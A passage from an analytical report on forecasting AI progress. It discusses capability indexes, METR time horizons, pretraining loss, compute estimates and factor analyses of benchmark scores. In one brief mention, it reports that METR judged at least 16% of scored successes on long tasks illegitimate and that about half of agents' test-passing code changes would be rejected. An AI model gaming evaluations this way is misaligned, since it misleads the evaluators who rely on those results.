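| Hardware price-performance | Hobbhahn and colleagues | 2006 | Each chip | 47 AI chips by 2023, fewer with prices | 1.4 times a year (2023 estimate) | Large buyers may not pay list prices |
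| Spending and investment | Cottier and colleagues; company accounts | 2016 for training costs | Each model; accounts are quarterly | A few dozen | 2.4 times a year for training costs (2024 estimate) | Accounts rarely separate training from other costs |
| Training data | Epoch AI | 2010 | Each model | A few dozen | 3.7 times a year for language models (2024 estimate) | Labs rarely disclose it, and size says little about quality |
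| ECI | Epoch AI | 2023 | Each model | 23 | 14 points a year | The mix of benchmarks changes |
| Time horizon | METR | 2019 | Each model METR tests | Under 20 | Doubles every 129 days, or 7 times a year | Too few long tasks |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2022, 2023 | Each model | About 12 at OpenAI | Falling about 7 times faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025 | Labs use different test data |

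The growth rates for the four inputs are two or three years old. They predate most of the recent data centre construction, so they may no longer hold.

The series also overlap only briefly. The standard ECI data start in 2023, which leaves 15 quarters through the third quarter of 2026. With seven predictors and 15 observations, the formula at the start of this report gives an expected squared forecast error of twice the noise variance, even before allowing for trends and breaks.

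### Seven series hold about five

Some of the series are tied together by arithmetic. Training compute equals spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so

log training compute = log spending + log compute per dollar

A panel with all three therefore contains only two separate series. Whichever one the forecaster adds last brings no new information.

The published growth rates don't quite satisfy this identity. Spending growth of 2.4 times a year and hardware improvement of 1.4 times multiply to 3.4, below the 4 to 5 estimated for compute. Matching that estimate would require compute per dollar to grow about 1.9 times a year. Developers may have used their chips more efficiently or switched to lower-precision arithmetic, which costs less per operation. The three estimates also cover different models and years. If a forecaster includes all three published series, the third mostly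 adds these discrepancies, which a regression could fit as if they were signal.

Training data has a similar link to compute. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of data. Log compute is therefore roughly a constant plus log parameters plus log data, so a panel with all three again has, in effect, only two separate series.

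No exact identity links the capability measures, but they score many of the same models and sometimes use the same benchmarks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Across these four models, the log of the time horizon has a 0.99 correlation with the ECI. Any two series that rise steadily are highly correlated, so this is weaker evidence of a common factor than it looks.

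From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon doubled for every 5.0-point rise in the ECI. It doubled every 3.4 points from o1 to GPT-5, and every 2.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. So the two measures rank the models in the same order but give different estimates of how much progress has sped up.

Pretraining loss adds information that the other two lack. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

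| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason step by step before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This training comes after pretraining, so it doesn't show up in the loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

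Removing the compute identity leaves six series. If the ECI and time horizons mostly measure the same thing, the number is closer to five.

### Many records are within the margin of error

Forecasters usually track the frontier, meaning the models that were the best when released. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits one ECI trend to 10 non-reasoning models and another to 13 reasoning models, each of which set a record for its group. The two groups overlap in time, and only 18 of the 23 models held the overall record when they came out.

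Filling in the days between releases doesn't add information. A daily series of the best score since GPT-4 has more than a thousand rows, but they contain the same 18 records.

Many of the records are also uncertain. Eleven of the reasoning models that followed the first one, o1-mini, have a published 90% interval, and for seven of these it extends below the previous record. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but its interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. But choosing the highest score at each date favors scores that are high by luck.

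METR's measurements are even noisier. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

The series may also be losing its newest observations. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* reports that the best time horizon had reached 16 hours, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon in October 2026. If the strongest models are missing because they are too strong to measure, a trend fitted to the rest can be biased downwards.

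According to Metavert, METR judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, every time horizon would shift by the same factor without changing the doubling time, but a proportionally larger error on long tasks would change the trend.

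Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most systematic test for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It uses four measures:

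- the ECI
- the log of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, a line with one break, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compared the curves in an expanding-window backtest, mainly by root mean squared error over the next six months. To check whether the ranking was stable, it also dropped single observations, or blocks of days in the daily versions of the data.

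On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show what shape it takes. Forecasts depend heavily on that shape, because a hyperbola, unlike a straight line, reaches infinity on a finite date.

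A single line fitted WeirdML V2 best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

The split between the two kinds of model also uses hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out.

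In Epoch's September 2026 data, the earlier trend is 6 points a year and the later one is 14. The first number depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, a score no model in the series beat for almost a year. A least-squares line through the other nine non-reasoning models rises by 10.8 points a year, which reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, but a ratio this sensitive to one observation isn't a solid basis for a forecast.

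The jump in level is more robust. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or 4.9 points above it if GPT-4 is left out. The data are therefore better evidence that reasoning models brought a one-off gain than that they permanently doubled the rate of progress.

METR's doubling times have fallen too. Its original 2025 estimate, based on models released since 2019, was about seven months. After revising its tasks in early 2026, METR estimated about four months for models released since the start of 2024 and about three months for those released in 2025. The later estimate of 129 days, reported by Metavert, covers models since 2023 and has a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval implies growth by a factor of 5 to 11 a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

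These estimates use overlapping sets of models, so they don't independently confirm a speed-up. They can also be revised. When METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, the equivalent of about a month of progress.

### Did it speed up again in 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for years and then dropped. OpenAI reports that it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that the model gave the correct next token was 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

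METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller gains. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

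The factor of seven depends on the years chosen for comparison. From GPT-3.5 to o3, the loss fell by about 0.03 a year, and seven times that is 0.2. From GPT-4 to o3, it fell by less than 0.015 in two years, and a fall of 0.2 a year would be more than 30 times faster than that rate. A break is easy to see either way, but a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer makes 10% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model's loss per token rises by 11%, because each token carries more information. That could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration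 look larger. The test data are also a small sample, drawn from OpenAI's own code.

Labs can fix these problems. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's results. Labs with different tokenizers could report loss per byte of text, though they would still need shared test data.

METR also examined progress at Anthropic, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence from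 the public version.

According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR itself cautions that the speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may be understated.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't reproduce the higher figure. A model may also finish training months before its release. If a forecaster dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the trend will appear to steepen even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. At 14 points a year, a three-month difference equals 3.5 points of progress.

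Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. It then rose 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If the second period ends 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is 16.4 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

The estimated speed-up depends just as much on the date chosen for the break. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated how much its index had sped up with Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The calculation excluded Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, because it wasn't a frontier model. It was only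 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos.

Epoch still fits one straight line to the whole reasoning era. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own), while mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch's.

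### The measurements may have changed along with the models

Several series could appear to speed up at the same time because they share a fault, so their agreement may be weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began training models for those skills. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress will look faster after the switch.

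Long tasks can have this effect because they chain many steps together. Suppose a model completes each step with probability 0.90 and its successor with probability 0.95. The success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task and from 12% to 36% on a 20-step task. METR's shortest tasks are single actions and its longer ones are whole projects, so progress could appear to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if reliability per step improves at a constant rate.

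The ECI separately estimates how sharply each benchmark distinguishes between models, which should remove some of this effect. In its fit, benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as sharp on average as older ones. This correction for sharpness assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, differing only in position and steepness. It also doesn't separate general gains in capability from gains mainly in the skills that newer benchmarks test.

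On this view, WeirdML V2 shows no break because it is a single benchmark whose contents didn't shift towards reasoning. This fits the data about as well as Epoch's explanation, which is that developers didn't train for the benchmark's conditions, and the series is too short to distinguish between them.

A forecaster should therefore count the three accelerating measures of 2024 as fewer than three pieces of evidence. Pretraining loss can't confirm or rule out that acceleration, because reasoning training doesn't affect the loss. It is more useful for 2026, when OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's index both showed faster progress. A benchmark artefact couldn't cause a sudden fall in loss on one fixed dataset. However, the two measures come from different companies, and each has its own problems.

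### Outsiders have overestimated compute

Training compute is the longest of the AI series and the most natural predictor of the others, but developers seldom disclose it. Outsiders estimate it from a model's size and amount of training data, or from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them. For most frontier models, outsiders have to guess at least one of these numbers.

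In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that some of the models used far less compute.

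Most of the 2026 Claude models used much less training compute than the long-run trend would have suggested. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023. Three years of growth at 4 times a year, the low end of the estimated range, would bring the largest models to about 1.3 × 10²⁷, at least 13 times what most of those Claude models used. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so estimates for other labs may be more accurate. Anthropic's largest models may also have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

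How much such errors harm a forecast depends on whether they change over time. If every estimate were three times too high, growth rates would be unaffected, because the constant error disappears when the forecaster differences the logs. A growing error inflates growth rates. If estimates were accurate in 2023 but ten times too high in 2026, true growth of 2.1 times a year would appear as 4.5 times. The forecaster would then credit compute with gains that came from better algorithms, and would overestimate how much progress would slow if spending on compute levelled off.

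The same errors can spread to other series. Researchers often estimate the cost of a training run from its compute and the price of chips, so an overestimate of compute raises estimated spending as well. The two series would then agree closely, partly because they share the same error.

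## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

In studies of benchmark scores, each row of data is an AI model, rather than a time period as in the economic panels, and each column is a benchmark. A factor is something that raises a model's scores on many benchmarks at once, and it has one value per model. To turn these values into a time series, a forecaster has to order the models by release date.

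Benchmark scores can have a strong common factor simply because they all rise with release date. Suppose developers improve five unrelated skills through separate work, and each skill has its own benchmark. Release date explains 60% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, and the rest is independent noise. Across models of all dates, any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.6, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68% of the variance. Among models released at the same time, the correlation is zero and the first component accounts for only 20%, the lowest possible share with five benchmarks.

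Real benchmarks rank models in closely similar ways. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

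A factor that is strong across existing models may also be unstable over time. Forecasting requires the loadings to stay the same for future models, and an analysis that pools all the models can't show whether they will.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. The predicted score is

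score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

This S-shaped curve rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means scores go from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On three imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 3, they would score:

| Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
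|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Only the middle benchmark clearly separates the two models. This is why a single benchmark is informative for a few years at most, and so makes a short time series.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs and gave them only about five scores per estimated parameter.

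As with the factors in a diffusion index, the data don't determine the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The absolute values are therefore arbitrary, but differences between models can be compared.

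The S-curve also reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks. A small increase in capability raises a score at a rate of a_b × score × (1 − score), which is largest at 50%. In a least-squares fit, a score's influence on the estimated capability grows with the square of this rate. A score of 95% therefore counts about 1/28 as much as a score of 50% on a benchmark with the same slope, and a score of 99% about 1/640 as much. As new models approach 100% on an old benchmark, it has less effect on their estimated capabilities, so nobody has to decide when to drop it.

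The method works less well for benchmarks that are still so hard that nearly all scores are close to zero, because many combinations of difficulty and slope fit those scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are somewhat too high. If errors in a benchmark's answer key cap scores at 95%, the fitted curve still implies that a model at the cap has room to improve.

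The fit skips missing scores. It can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models link them. For example, a 2023 model may have scores only on old tests and a 2026 model only on new ones. Models from 2024 with scores on both show how much harder the new tests are, which puts all the models on one scale. If few models form the link, an error in their scores shifts all the estimates on one side of it relative to the other. The paper therefore leaves out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, and Epoch AI applies the same minimum to the published index.

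Scores aren't missing at random, because developers choose which results to report. Epoch AI reduces the resulting bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### How the ECI compares with a diffusion index

When scores are near 50%, the curve is almost a straight line:

score ≈ 0.5 + (a_b/4)(C_m − D_b)

This is the first equation of the factor model, with a single factor C_m and a loading of a_b/4. Both methods minimise squared errors over the panel and can skip missing cells. Both also give too much weight to benchmarks that are near-copies of each other. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the ECI, although the questions and answers would be the same.

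The ECI's curve lets a benchmark's score stop responding to capability, whereas the loadings in a linear factor model are constant. The ECI always has one factor, while a diffusion-index forecaster chooses the number. The ECI also has no second equation linking the factor to a variable to forecast. Its fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume the steady rise found in the ECI over time.

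Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks in its index in mid-2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven more additions in July. Because Epoch AI refits all the data together, a new result can slightly change the scores of old models. A fair backtest would therefore need the index as it stood on each past date, just as economic backtests need unrevised figures. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model to give the scores better-justified uncertainty estimates.

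Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks and curve. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the frontier rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the runs between 0.43 and 0.64. With all the benchmarks, it rose by 0.55. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve. Capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report were 0.12 units higher than those from other benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. A difference that large could easily be chance.

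They also checked the index against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the log of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both measures, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This favours combining benchmarks, although scores and time horizons both rose over time, which probably inflates both R² values.

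### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the idea of extracting a few factors from benchmark scores and using them to predict other results. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to its training compute, and estimating them requires training similar models of several sizes. Ruan and colleagues used existing models instead.

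"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (Ruan et al., 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

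Their method then has two more steps:

1. Within each family, capability rises in a straight line with the log of training compute. The line's height and slope differ between families, because some developers get more out of the same compute.
2. Performance on a harder task is an S-shaped function of the components, and the same function applies to every family.

The second step closely resembles a diffusion index's forecasting equation, with models in place of months. Ruan and colleagues fitted it on models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks. It also predicted abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. With scores from enough models, these abilities followed a smooth curve.

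Predicting GPT-4's results this way required its own scores on the ordinary benchmarks, so the method predicts one kind of result from another for a model that already exists. Forecasting a future model would first require predicting its components. The first step can predict these from compute, but only for a family whose line is already known, and a new training method may start a new family.

### What remains after adjusting for model size

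If bigger models are better at everything, a common factor might only measure size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download.

For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve relating scores to the number of parameters and kept the residuals. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64 for the scores and 0.48 for the residuals, so most of the agreement remained. Some of the remaining correlation may be due to scale, because models with the same number of parameters can have very different amounts of training data.

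Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size. In a standard factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors captured. In a factor model that included parameter count, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But the second factor model also transformed the scores to undo their S-shape. With the same transformation and no parameter count, the figures were almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The dominant factor disappeared because of the transformation, so this comparison doesn't show that the factor was a proxy for size.

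Kearns then tested how well the capabilities estimated by each method predicted the best 20% of scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. The new model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant, and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it. Both had much lower errors than parameter count, so the common factors contain a lot of information that parameter count doesn't.

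### What remains after adjusting for release date

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, so two studies from 2026 adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed the linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

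That share is well above what would remain if the scores had only a trend in common. In the earlier example of five unrelated skills, removing the trend would cut the share from 68% to 20% in a large sample. With only 19 models, chance correlations would push it above 20%, but in Krakauer's randomly shuffled data the share exceeded 41% only one time in 20.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran a larger test on more recent models. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. The main sample had 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing the data.

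The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark's scores reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just below Zhu's threshold of 15, and its 95% interval ranges from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The fall was 24.1 points when the data had one row per model instead of one per configuration.

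| Study | Models and benchmarks | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 and 19 | Parameter count | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 and 5 | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, all configurations | 96 and 12 | Release date | First factor's share | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model | 89 and 12 | Release date | First factor's share | 90.2% | 66.1% |

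The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but in every case the common factor shrank and was still large. Subtracting a straight line may also remove too little of the trend, because scores on most benchmarks rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, and the residuals still share some of that curve.

### Is one factor enough?

One factor predicts most scores well but misses differences between developers. In Ho and colleagues' fit, Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern with principal components. The first component captured about half the variance of the data behind the ECI. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but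 the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. A high score on it meant that a model was relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

The most detailed comparison of factor structures, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. It scored six structures on how well each predicted answers that weren't used to fit it. A score of 1 means the structure always gives right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

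| Structure | Accuracy on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 |
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.95 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.73 |
| General factor above the benchmark factors | 0.94 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.77 |

The last structure fitted the correlations between questions best but was one of the two worst at prediction, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, a structure that matched the best accuracy in the table. Unrelated factors without a general one fitted the correlations worst. Some questions remained correlated in ways that none of the six structures explained.

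They also warn that the models aren't independent, because many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. If 4,000 models formed 100 groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would count as only about 195 independent models under the formula for near-copies. Kearns's sample comes from the same leaderboard, so it also contains less evidence than its thousands of rows suggest. Who submitted a model and how they documented it accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

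Zhu tested in two ways whether there was one factor or several, and the results differed. Using a standard test that keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce, Zhu found one factor both before and after adjusting for date. The four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, which Zhu calls economic, did not form a separate factor in this test.

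In the second test, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, testing each prediction on models not used in the fit. The table gives the best result for each set of predictors.

| Predictors | Share of variance predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.46 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three factors | 0.81 |
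| First of the three factors alone | 0.11 |

Using three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The gain was about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra factors hold information about the whole set of tests, not only economic work.

This result depends on the type of regression. Several factors predicted better than one index under ridge regression and another linear method, but worse under two methods based on decision trees. The tree methods had larger errors with either set of predictors, which is a reason to trust the linear result more. However, a robust second dimension would probably have improved predictions under both types of method.

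Rotation explains the last row of the table, which looks odd because the first factor holds most of the common variance. Zhu rotated the three factors so that each is tied to its own group of benchmarks, which spreads general ability across all three. Using only one of them discards most of the information about general ability. A forecaster who wants a single index should use the average, the first principal component or the ECI rather than the first rotated factor.

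Zhu didn't fit on old models to predict new ones, so the test isn't a backtest. A gain of this size could disappear if the relations between benchmarks change.

### Has the common factor changed between eras?

Krakauer tried to answer this by dividing models into four eras and computing the first component separately for each. The four benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

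| Era | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the common factor was strongest when every developer was scaling up similar models, and it weakened as they specialised and began to train models to reason. The last row can't support this, because its share of 64% is close to what noise alone would produce. Four unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 25% in a very large sample, but with only four models, chance correlations raise the average to about 60%. Krakauer calls the last era's result descriptive and notes that four models are too few for a significance test.

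The fall between the two middle eras is better supported. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each era, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the drop to real divergence between models, because each era is too short for a trend over time to matter much.

A narrower range of models could have the same effect. Suppose every benchmark responds equally to general ability and has the same amount of independent noise. With five benchmarks, if the first component's share is 92%, ability contributes nine times as much variance as the noise. If the spread of ability among models halves, its variance falls to a quarter and the first component's share falls to about 75%, even though the relationship between ability and scores hasn't changed. Models released in mid-2024 may well have been closer together than those released the year before, especially on tests where the best were nearing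 100%.

The "great rotation" that Krakauer describes is a small change in the factor. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 changed the direction of the factor's weights by 6.4 degrees. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.994, so the index is almost the same before and after. Removing only DeepSeek V3 from the full sample also changes the direction by 5.6 degrees, which suggests an unusual model more than a new era.

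Krakauer also found that the correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative after removing the first component, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign that models trade one skill against another. But this component was nearly a plain average of five benchmarks, so removing it makes each model's five residuals add up to about zero, and a high residual on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones elsewhere. That alone forces the average correlation to be about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH was still positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests groups of related skills in addition to the general factor.

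The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the factor has changed. A better test would run several dozen models from each era on the same varied set of unsaturated benchmarks and compare the loadings between eras.

### General capability or a shared trend?

A shared upward trend explains only part of the common factor. In Zhu's data, release date and scale predicted 46% of the variance of the economic benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmarks predicted 77%. If the benchmarks had only release date and scale in common, the average would have predicted little more than those two did.

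Zhu also argues against treating the date-related part as an error to remove. Later models have newer data, better algorithms and more training after pretraining, so the part of their scores related to release date contains real progress. Removing it is useful for someone choosing between models released in the same month, but a forecaster of AI progress wants to predict that part.

Controlling for release date also can't show why benchmark scores are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do many things. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Even in the contingent world, models released on the same day would have correlated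 scores, because the developers with the most money and talent can improve more skills at once.

As Epoch AI says, the pattern in Claude's scores is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic tasks, and its models didn't become equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on training data for particular industries. That spending would be less necessary if gains in one area carried over easily to others, although developers might spend the money in either world.

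In the deep world, a model's ECI should predict its score on a new kind of task, once a few other models' scores have shown how hard the task is. In the contingent world, a skill that nobody trains for could lag far behind the index. The index would keep rising only while developers could afford to improve everything at once, and a change in their priorities or budgets would cause a structural break in the loadings.

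## Forecasts of AI progress from indexes and averaged models

Published forecasts of AI progress use parts of both methods. Some predict a single capability index and convert it into benchmark scores. Others average over several models or assumptions, weighting them mostly by judgement. None of the forecasts described here extracts factors from a panel of compute, data and investment series, or weights models by their marginal likelihoods on such a panel.

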